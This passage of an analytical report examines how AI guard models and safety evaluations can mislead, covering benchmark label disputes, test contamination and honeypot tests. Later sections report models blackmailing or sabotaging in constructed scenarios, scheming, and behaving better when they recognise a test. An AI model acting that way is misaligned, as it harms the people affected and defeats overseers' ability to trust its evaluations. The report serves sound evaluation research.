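| Benchmark | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
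|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| Average of all seven benchmarks | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard, calculated by taking the better column for each benchmark. PolyGuard's average of 87.0 is higher than Qwen3Guard's under either fixed rule but lower than the reported figure. The team discloses this method, and a customer could choose the setting that suits its own policy. But choosing the setting by test score is a form of tuning on the test, which the team could have avoided by following each benchmark's written policy.

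The Qwen team assigned the "Controversial" label by training models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marking the items on which the models' predictions conflicted. These may not be the items that people disagree about.

### Agreement depends on the type of harm

*LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) presents a moderation classifier for Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. To check the paper's labels, 95 crowd workers labelled 11,997 online comments, with three workers per comment. All three agreed 95.5 percent of the time on whether a comment encouraged self-harm, compared with 70.6 percent for hateful content and 67.3 percent for toxic content.

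The workers agreed least often, on 52.9 percent of comments, about whether a comment was unsafe at all. A comment is unsafe if it fits any of LionGuard's seven categories, so disagreement about one category can lead to disagreement about the overall label. Foo and Khoo also found that workers tended to mark more comments unsafe, which reduced agreement on comments that were generally safe.

These figures aren't corrected for chance. If three people each labelled a random 1.5 percent of comments "self-harm", all three would agree on about 95.6 percent of comments. The language models that labelled Foo and Khoo's whole dataset found self-harm in only 0.06 percent of it, so the high agreement may mostly reflect how rare the category is. Toxic comments were far more common, so there were more opportunities to disagree about them.

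Automated judges also differ by type of harm. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) studied whether language models give more harmful answers when they can draw on retrieved documents. They put 346 harmful questions to five models under four conditions: without documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic, and with unrelated documents. Three guard models then judged the replies. The table shows the share of replies each guard flagged as unsafe.

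| Type of harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All types | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

The overall rates are similar, but ShieldGemma flagged only about one of the 400 replies on fraud. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard agreed more with each other (kappa 0.66) than either did with ShieldGemma (0.47 and 0.48).

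ShieldGemma applied four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. None of these plainly covers fraud, so it may have applied its policies correctly when it let those replies through. This doesn't explain the disagreement over chemical weapons, which all three guards should classify as dangerous. The guards either set different boundaries for dangerous content or make different mistakes.

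The benchmark counts a reply as unsafe if at least two guards flag it. On fraud, this nearly always means that both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard must flag it, so the standard for counting a reply as unsafe is stricter than on weapons. Indira Saravanan and Fraser still found broadly the same trends whichever guard they used. Comparisons between the four conditions are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates of harm.

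### Testing a guard under someone else's policy

ShieldGemma's results on fraud illustrate a wider problem in comparing guards. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), developers usually train and test a guard under one fixed policy. Comparing guards from several companies on one benchmark requires mapping their categories onto the benchmark's. *Lost in Localization* (2025) does this for ten guards in its benchmark, RabakBench. An eleventh, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, accepts a policy in its instructions, so it receives the benchmark's taxonomy directly.

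Translating between taxonomies can't add a category that a guard lacks. If a fifth of a benchmark's harmful prompts concern scams, a guard whose policy ignores scams will have a false negative rate of at least 20 percent, however well it applies that policy, unless it flags some of those prompts by accident. A guard that the benchmark's authors trained on the same taxonomy doesn't have this problem. *LionGuard 2* (2025) avoids part of the problem by leaving out results for categories that a guard doesn't support. For example, it gives no self-harm score for Google's Model Armor.

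A catch-all category causes a similar problem. When Abdelnasser and colleagues combined several Arabic safety datasets, they mapped the labels to a standard list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry body. Misinformation that causes material harm didn't fit any single hazard, so they labeled it "Others (harm)" and counted it as harmful. A guard that followed the MLCommons list exactly could lose points for letting such a prompt through.

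Developers can also use policy differences to excuse real mistakes. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a safety judge that sometimes disagreed with the labels in HarmBench, a benchmark of attempts to make models produce forbidden content. The paper attributes these disagreements to HarmBench's focus on whether an attack succeeds and to its mixture of several companies' rules. This explanation is plausible for borderline cybersecurity questions. Independent annotators could test it by labelling the disputed items once under each policy.

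Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, compared their guard for Polish text with several others on 3,000 real prompts. Annotators judged every prompt that any guard had flagged, using each guard's own taxonomy in turn. The published percentages imply that Bielik Guard flagged 85 prompts, 66 of them correctly. The smallest Qwen3Guard also flagged 66 correctly by its own taxonomy, but it wrongly flagged 515, compared with 19 for Bielik Guard.

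A biased translation between taxonomies is unlikely to explain the large gap in false alarms. However, nobody labelled the prompts that every guard let through, so the comparison can't show which guard misses the most harm. Wróbel and colleagues also accept that part of the gap reflects differences in what the guards are designed to detect. A company with its own policy will still need its own labels, which *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) recommends for users whose policy differs from the one behind its taxonomy.

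### One settled label or the spread of judgements

Many teams settle each dispute between annotators and keep a single label. A guard that can only allow or block a request has to do one or the other, and a company needs it to follow one policy consistently. Settling disputes works well when someone has misread the task, but it can also make a close vote on a value judgement look like a fact.

Wróbel and colleagues keep the spread of judgements instead. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 Polish texts, and the team trained Bielik Guard on the percentage of volunteers who put each text in each category. If 66 percent call a text hateful, the guard is trained to give it a hate score near 0.66. The scores distinguish a narrow majority from unanimous agreement, and companies can set their own threshold for intervening.

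Wróbel and colleagues still need yes-or-no labels to calculate F1 scores, so they count a text as hateful if at least 60 percent of its annotators said so. This again reduces the annotators' judgments to a single answer, which can depend on who was on the panel. A panel of eight would need five votes to reach the cut-off, so if the public were evenly split over a text, a random panel of that size would label it hateful about 36 percent of the time. The team also compares predicted and actual percentages directly, and the predictions are typically off by about 12 points. This measure suits their method better because it needs no cut-off.

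The Bielik Guard team publishes no agreement statistic, arguing that such measures assume a single "correct" label. But kappa, one such statistic, only measures whether people choose the same label, and a low value can be evidence of the disagreement the team wants to preserve. Omitting agreement statistics also makes the guard's results harder to interpret. The larger version of Bielik Guard has an F1 score of 0.915 for sexual content but only 0.667 for hate. The team suggests that hate is more subjective, which is plausible, but readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from disagreement between people and how much from a weak classifier.

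The same percentage can also reflect different opinions. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare asking raters for one answer with asking for every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 60 percent of a panel choose "safe" and 40 percent choose "harmful". The raters may firmly disagree, or they may all think either label is reasonable and have picked one because the form required it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers can't distinguish these cases, even if raters make no mistakes. Adding an option for "either is reasonable" solves the problem.

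They also tested whether this matters when researchers choose a language model to judge other systems, using a case study of five models and toxic comments. One method picked the model that best matched the majority label, and another used estimates of how many people would accept each answer. Each person in the data had given only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

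If no raters would have accepted both answers, the majority-label method picked the best model, which made the same allow-or-suppress decision as the human raters on 61 percent of comments. The method that keeps the spread of ratings picked a model that did so on only 6 percent. If 40 percent of raters would have accepted both answers, the majority-label method's choice matched the human decisions on 42 percent of comments and the other method's on 96 percent. Keeping the spread can therefore lead to a much better or much worse choice of model, depending on how many raters would have accepted both answers, and only the raters can provide that information.

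The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. In the worst case, judges chosen with the usual single-answer methods performed 31 percent worse than those chosen using all reasonable answers. This is a good reason to let annotators accept more than one label. A team can still settle on one label for the guard to follow, as long as it keeps the original answers.

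### Finding out why a label is disputed

Repeated labelling can distinguish labelling mistakes from an unclear policy. Suppose the household engineers have about 105 disputed prompts from their fresh test. They first ask the same annotators to relabel the prompts a few weeks later, under the same policy and without seeing their earlier answers. If an annotator who had missed the word "bank" now chooses "fraud" like everyone else, the dispute probably came from a mistake. Annotators who keep changing their answers may find the policy unclear, or may think that either answer is reasonable.

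For the disputes that remain, the engineers clarify the policy, for example by telling annotators to choose every category that applies. They recruit new annotators and randomly give half of them the old wording and half the new. If agreement is clearly higher with the new wording, the old wording was at least part of the problem. Without the group using the old wording, the engineers couldn't tell whether the clarification helped or the new annotators were more careful. They should also include some prompts that nobody disputed, in case the new wording causes new disagreements.

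Even with a clear policy, annotators may disagree about whether the assistant should explain, for example, how to read a teenager's messages in secret. The engineers can ask annotators what the policy requires and, separately, whether they agree with it. If annotators give the same answer to the first question and different answers to the second, they understand the policy but differ in their values, and more labels won't resolve that difference. The company has to choose a policy, and it can report the guard's score under each serious alternative so that customers with other priorities can see how much the choice affects the score.

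## How much tuning on the scenarios raises the score

Guards usually score lower on new scenarios than on familiar ones, and published gaps range from a few percentage points to almost the whole scale. A gap measures the effect of familiarity only if the two sets of scenarios are otherwise alike. Suppose the household engineers' old test contains direct questions about poisons, and their new one contains requests disguised as training material for pharmacists. The guard may do worse on the new test because its requests are harder to recognise, in which case a guard that had seen neither set would also do worse on it.

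### Ten guards on public and new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Richard Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones of his own. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best score on the public prompts, 91.0 percent, but scored 33.8 percent on the new ones, a gap of 57 points. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that the guards overfitted to public benchmarks or were trained on them, but he acknowledges that he can't prove this.

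Besides novelty, the two sets differ in their share of benign prompts. By the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that allowed everything would score 38 percent on the public set and 7 percent on the new one, a gap of almost 32 points that is unrelated to familiarity with the prompts.

Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all the harmful prompts and on all the benign ones, which is enough to estimate the gap for harmful prompts alone. The last column of the table shows a range because he doesn't say how many of the ten new benign prompts each guard got right. A negative number means the guard did better on the new prompts.

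| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Gap on harmful prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 47 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

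On harmful prompts alone, Llama Guard 3's 26-point gap nearly disappears. It missed more than 70% of the harmful prompts in both sets, and scored better on the public set only because that set contained many benign prompts, which it correctly allowed. The three most accurate guards still lose at least 31 points, so something other than the benign prompts must explain their results.

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first by that standard. But a guard can also have a small gap between sets because it does badly on all of them. This one caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set, and in 11.1 percent of its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. It scored 16 points higher than Qwen3Guard on the new prompts, which should matter more to a buyer than either guard's gap. But it also refused about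 a quarter of all benign prompts, which barely affects its score on a set with only ten of them.

The gap for the better guards may come largely from the style of the new prompts. One public prompt asks for a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency, while in one of the new prompts, someone claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get into the supplier database. Young chose styles he expected to work, and acknowledges that this may have biased the comparison. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 96.8 percent on requests disguised as company business and 76.6 percent on requests disguised as research.

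Error rates also differ greatly among the public prompts. The guards misclassified 9 to 28 percent of the harmful JailbreakBench prompts, depending on the category, but about 55 percent of the prompts in two public jailbreak collections. Developers could have trained on any of these. They may have used JailbreakBench more, but it seems at least as likely that its plain requests are easier to catch than the disguised ones in the collections. If so, a change of style can move the error rate by 30 points or more even when novelty stays the same.

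Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. One hard new prompt that Young gives as an example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Many policies would allow that question. His annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.89, but a guard applying a different policy could lose points for a reasonable verdict.

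With a sample of 145, chance could shift the score by about 8 points either way, which is too little to explain Qwen3Guard's fall. The fall is worrying for anyone who expects disguised requests, but it doesn't show how much prior exposure to the public prompts raised Qwen3Guard's score on them. To separate novelty from difficulty, Young would have needed new prompts as blunt as the public ones, or public prompts disguised as professional requests in the same way as his new ones.

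### A detector tested on a different task

*GuardNet* reports a more extreme result. Neves and colleagues compare their own small detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks with several others. One of these, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had generated for the project, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 prompts. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence of memorisation, since the language model may have reproduced well-known attacks that protectai-v2 had trained on. They don't show that any of the 50 prompts were in its training data.

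A simpler explanation is that the detector was built for a different task. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the company developed it to find prompt injections, and it "does not detect jailbreak attacks". JBB-Behaviors contains neither injections nor jailbreak attacks. *JailbreakBench* (2024) describes it as 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same topics. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and its benign counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used donations. Neither contains a hidden instruction. A perfect injection detector would flag none of the 200 prompts, so its F1 score would be zero. The fall from 1.000 to 0.000 is therefore due mostly, and perhaps entirely, to the change of task.

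The F1 score of zero also depends on the threshold. Neves and colleagues present it as the best F1 score over a range of thresholds, but a detector that flags everything in a set of 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts gets 0.667, so a complete search could not have ended at zero. The detector's AUC on the same prompts was 0.600, so it ranked harmful prompts above benign ones slightly more often than chance.

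GuardNet's own score fell from 0.923 on the 50 generated prompts to 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors. This comparison involves the same change of task, and 0.714 is only slightly above the score for flagging every prompt. Part of the higher score also came from tuning the threshold. On the 50 prompts, GuardNet scored about 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. With so few prompts, some of that improvement is probably luck.

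Protect AI provides a fairer comparison for its own detector, because the task stayed the same. Accuracy was 99.93 percent on the evaluation set used during training and 95.25 percent on 20,000 prompts from datasets that the company had not trained on. The detector still caught 99.74 percent of the attacks, so almost all the additional errors were false alarms. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points, but the error rate rose from 7 to 475 in 10,000. The new datasets may also have been harder, however. The drop in AUC that Fomin reported, from 0.997 to 0.912, has the same limitation, because leaving out a dataset changes the source and style of the prompts as well as their familiarity.

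### A new test made to match an old one

A new test isolates familiarity better when it matches the old one in source, style and difficulty. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures closely for their image tests, but their new images still seem to have been slightly harder. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to build matching tests for language models and to check the match before drawing conclusions. They called such a test a retro-holdout, meaning one written after a benchmark's release that could pass for a part its makers had held back.

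They chose TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. They wrote each new question by picking an original at random and imitating its topic, sentence structure and number of answer options. They left out facts that had emerged since the benchmark's release, and in their guide they recommend reproducing the original benchmark's rate of mistakes. They wrote everything without a model's help so that models wouldn't influence the questions.

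The work covered only part of one TruthfulQA category, misconceptions. TruthfulQA selected many of its questions by discarding the ones that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. OpenAI no longer offers that version, so nobody can repeat the filtering, and Haimes and colleagues used only the questions that had not gone through it.

They then tried to tell the old and new questions apart in four ways:

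| Check | Result | Expected if the sets match |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference for three models from before TruthfulQA's release | 1.2 to 3.3 points | About 0 |
| A trained classifier guesses which set a question comes from | 53.7% correct | 50% |
| People pick the new question out of three | 31.3% correct | 33.3% |
| Similarity in meaning among the original questions | *p* = 6.7% | *p* above 5% |

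The new set passed all four checks, the last one narrowly. These checks can catch small differences. When Haimes and colleagues applied some of them to 50 questions from GSM1k, another team's careful imitation of a school mathematics benchmark, their classifier could tell these from the originals slightly more often than chance would explain.

Some of the 20 models tested scored up to 16 points higher on the original questions. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B, an open model. These are all old systems now, so the figures are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies.

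Passing the checks doesn't prove that the two sets are equally hard. For one of the older models, the difference in difficulty had a margin of error of 8 points. Weak models can also do equally badly on hard and very hard questions, just as a young child would on secondary-school and university mathematics (Haimes and colleagues give a similar example). TruthfulQA may have used up the best-known misconceptions, leaving more obscure ones for the new test. A strong model would then do better on the original questions even if it had never seen them, and part of the 16 points would be due to the difference in difficulty.

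A close match between the original and new questions can also hide some of the effect of tuning. If practice on the original questions helps a model with any question written in the same way, its scores will rise on both sets, and the difference between them won't include that rise.

### Gains that spread through a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured this hidden rise by controlling the training themselves. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of a random half of each benchmark, and also on exact copies. They call the reworded versions "semantic duplicates" and their presence in training data "soft contamination."

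The table gives accuracy in percent. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and its related benchmark is HumanEval.

| Benchmark and type of copy | Before training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3, 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
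| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Scores on both halves of MuSR rose by more than 20 points, but the gap between them was less than one point, so comparing only the halves would wrongly suggest that the training had not inflated the score. With exact copies of MBPP, the model improved mainly on the tasks it had practised, and the gap between the halves was 14 points. Comparing randomly split halves can therefore detect a model that has learned particular answers, but it can miss one that has learned how a benchmark's questions work.

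The same could happen to a guard. If the household engineers trained it on a random 80 percent of a public benchmark and tested it on the rest, its score on the rest could be inflated almost as much as its score on the training prompts. Leaving out whole datasets helps only if none of them closely resembles a dataset kept in training. Fomin merged two of his datasets for this reason. Both came from games built on identical instructions to protect a password, so leaving out only one would have kept very similar prompts in training.

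Practice on a similar topic did not have the same effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its training data that were closest to MuSR questions without duplicating them, its accuracy on MuSR stayed between 65 and 69 percent. The same procedure for ZebraLogic lowered accuracy on that benchmark from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. So the gains on MuSR came from practising its particular kind of problem. But the practice problems came with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and better worked answers produced larger gains. Some of the improvement may be a real skill at reasoning through stories like those in MuSR, which didn't show up on the related benchmark because it was too hard.

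The MBPP results show why the choice of related benchmark matters. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Both benchmarks ask for short programs, so the model may have become better at programming in general, or only at tasks of that type. In either case, not all of the MBPP gain is inflation. The ZebraLogic results are also harder to interpret than the MuSR results, because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic.

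In these experiments the model trained on little except the benchmark. To get closer to ordinary training, Spiesberger and colleagues compared copies of three models, each trained on 10,000 examples. For one copy, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates of the questions in one half of MuSR, four per question. The table shows how much higher that copy scored than the one trained without duplicates after ten passes through the data.

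| Model | Lead on the half used in training | Lead on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The familiar half gained only 3 to 6 points more than the other half, so a random split would have missed most of the rise in all three models. Olmo's result is the least certain, because its two copies did equally well on the other half after five passes, and part of the later lead came from the clean copy falling from 57.4 to 51.0 percent.

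The dose of four duplicates per question is also an estimate, based on how often duplicates of MBPP tasks occur in Olmo 3's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates of MuSR in that data. Large companies probably train on more duplicates, since they often reword text to produce more data, but their training sets are also far larger and more varied.

### A plausible range and how to narrow it

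The better-controlled comparisons suggest that training on test scenarios or close variants raises the score by zero to about 20 points. MuSR is at the top of this range, while semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles gave almost no gain. With a more realistic amount of this material in training, scores on practised MuSR questions rose by 13 to 17 points, and the TruthfulQA comparison showed a rise of up to 16. Young's 57-point difference doesn't extend the range, because it could come mostly from difficulty or mostly from familiarity.

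The controlled comparisons all concern training on examples, and none involved a guard. Developers who write a rule for every failed scenario can raise the score to 100 percent from any starting point, so AgentTrust's score could be inflated by much more or much less than 20 points.

An experiment with two copies of the same guard would give a firmer answer. The household engineers could tune one copy on their familiar scenarios and give the other the same amount of training on unrelated ones. They would then test both copies on the familiar scenarios and on new ones that match them as closely as possible. If *F* is a copy's score on the familiar scenarios and *N* its score on the new ones, then:

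inflation = (*F* − *N*) for the tuned copy − (*F* − *N*) for the other copy

Suppose the tuned copy scores 97 percent on the familiar scenarios and 88 percent on the new ones, while a copy that wasn't tuned on either set scores 85 and 82 percent. The tuned copy drops by 9 points and the other copy by 3, which suggests that the new scenarios are harder by about 3 points. The remaining 6 points are inflation in the tuned copy's score on the familiar scenarios. Tuning also raised the score on the new scenarios from 82 to 88 percent, and the engineers can count that as a real improvement on scenarios of that kind. Matching the two sets perfectly is less important with the second copy, because its scores show how much they differ in difficulty.

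Suppose one copy is right and the other wrong on 16 percent of the familiar scenarios and 10 percent of the new ones. With 1,000 scenarios in each set, the engineers could then measure the inflation in this example to within about 3 points. With 145 in each, as in Young's new set, the margin would be about 8 points, too wide to detect an inflation of 6 points. The engineers should also repeat the training several times, since the score of Olmo's clean copy changed by more than 6 points between its fifth and tenth passes.

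The answer will still depend on who writes the new scenarios. If the engineers reuse their own templates, anything the tuned copy has learned about those templates will look like real improvement, as it did on the second half of MuSR. They could avoid this by adding a second new set from an outside author and measuring the inflation on each set separately. Outsiders can't run the experiment on a guard like Qwen3Guard unless its developer trains a second copy without the public prompts.

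## Whether training on the scenarios changes behaviour or only the score

Training on test scenarios can make a model behave better in general or only in situations that resemble the test, and the test score alone can't show which has happened. The household engineers could find out by trying new prompts on their guard. This is harder to check in a language model that acts as an agent, because serious misbehaviour is rare and the model may notice it is being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the most detailed experiments. The results suggest that training on close copies of a test improves a model's wider behaviour less than its score implies, though they are open to more explanations than Anthropic's summary suggests.

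### Training Claude on honeypots

A honeypot evaluation places a model in a constructed situation that gives it an opportunity to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's honeypots, the model has access to a company's email and reads that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. It can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose the affair. Two other honeypots give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

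*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 by how often, on average, the model misbehaved in these three honeypots. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, in which an assistant could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had not used such means. The table shows the results, with the amount of data in tokens (words or parts of words).

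| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, assistant also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations giving advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues generated responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be transparent and to leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instructions before training. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of examples, but it explained why more often in the second. The researchers concluded that a model learns more from the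 reasons for an action than from the action alone.

In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much the automated defences should be allowed to do without staff approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, because people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Training on these conversations matched the results of training on the best honeypot data, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens.

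The copy of Sonnet 4 trained on advice also had the lowest overall rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Its rate was below those of the copies trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. They consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

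The same pattern appears in released models. Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the generated honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96 percent of runs and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 had been trained on that kind of scenario.

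Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible when the problem is narrow, such as a model's weakness to one particular jailbreak or the household guard's trouble with crime-novel requests. But few users will ever recreate Kyle's emails. The blackmail test matters because a model's behaviour in it may indicate how the model acts in other conflicts, and training on copies of the test can invalidate that inference.

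### What the comparisons leave open

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in more than their exposure to honeypots. Anthropic also improved its other training data, training environments and rewards between the Claude 4 models and Opus 4.5, so any of these changes could explain why the later models behave better in unfamiliar situations.

The copies of Sonnet 4 make a fairer comparison because they started as the same model. But the advice data differed from the honeypot data in quality as well as in similarity to the test. Claude rewrote each advice response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only to 19 percent. Most of the benefit depended on the rewriting, and Kutasov and colleagues report no honeypot data rewritten in the same way. Such data might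 also have done well on the wider assessment, so the experiment shows that dissimilar data can work but doesn't rule out similar data.

The honeypots were a development set for the advice data too, although Kutasov and colleagues call them "held out" because the advice conversations contain no such scenarios. The researchers tried many versions of their datasets and judged them by the honeypot results. They also generated the advice data from a summary of the failure they wanted to fix, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its interests. Luck in choosing between datasets can't explain a fall from 22 to 1 percent, but the 1 percent figure is weak evidence about failures that nobody had summarised in advance.

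Some of the training was less like the test. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although Anthropic did not write the stories to be about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also sped up improvement on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. These results are good evidence that training can carry over to very different situations. But they all come from the same few honeypots, so they don't show how far the improvement extends.

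Selection by honeypot score should distort the wider assessment less. But Anthropic designed and ran that assessment, and it used another Claude model as the auditor in its main audits of Opus 4.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a partial outside check. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, a report on the model's testing, AISI found no sabotage of safety research by either Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Opus 4.5. AISI tested only for this type of misbehaviour, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that Sonnet 4.5 behaves worse elsewhere.

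### When a model recognises the test

Training may make a model better at spotting honeypots without making it less inclined to misbehave. Its score would then improve even if its behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests may depend partly on recognising them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic found the model's internal signals for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. These signals were active when the model read the blackmail emails. When Anthropic suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

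*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing such signals raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent. Zvi's *No Space Like J-Space* quotes Anthropic on what appears to be the same experiment, in which the share of runs where the model said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Recognising the test therefore explains some of the perfect score. If suppression had removed that recognition completely and done nothing else, the roughly 93 percent of runs without blackmail would be evidence of better behaviour. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and interfering with its internal signals may change its behaviour in other ways.

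OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, met the same difficulty in September 2025. They trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims by deceiving people) and tested them in environments outside the training. New environments rule out memorised answers, but a model may still recognise them as tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the training was only a partial solution. The models often mentioned the evaluation in their reasoning, and they misbehaved more when the researchers removed this awareness. Some of the apparent improvement in new environments may therefore depend on the models knowing they were being tested.

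How often a model mentions tests is a poor measure of how well it recognises them. In AISI's trials, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 17.1 percent of runs with reasoning, compared with 36.3 percent for Sonnet 4.5, but it was 2 to 3 percent more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 when asked to tell tests from real use. Anthropic also found that signals linked to storytelling grew stronger on all three honeypots during Opus 4.5's training, and suggests that one reason may be that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction or role-play. If so, the perfect score of a model that never trained on the generated honeypots is also open to doubt. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more than earlier ones did, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

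### Learning what tests look like

A model could learn to recognise tests without seeing any test scenario. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) trained three models on generated documents describing seven typical features of evaluations, including ethical dilemmas, conflicting goals and unusual access to information. They then ran several safety tests, including Agentic Misalignment, the family of honeypots that contains the blackmail scenario. The table shows harmful behaviour in that test among responses where the model didn't refuse. The control texts were random web pages for GLM and Qwen3, and documents from an earlier experiment for Nemotron.

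| Model | Before training | After documents about evaluations | After control texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 39.7% | 2.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 | 37.0% | 8.8% | 41.7% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 18.7% | 8.3% | 8.0% |

Nemotron and Qwen3 improved far more than their controls. GLM did no better after training on text about evaluations than after training on random web pages, so the controls don't rule out a general effect of extra training. On two other tests, GLM refused harmful requests less often than before.

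Nemotron and Qwen3 still behaved more safely on most tests when the researchers counted only responses that never mentioned an evaluation. Deckenbach and colleagues conclude that knowledge of how evaluations work can inflate safety scores without leaving any visible trace. Documents about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas may instead have made the models more cautious in general. Nemotron also refused 12.2 percent of harmless requests, up from 4.5 percent, which fits this explanation.

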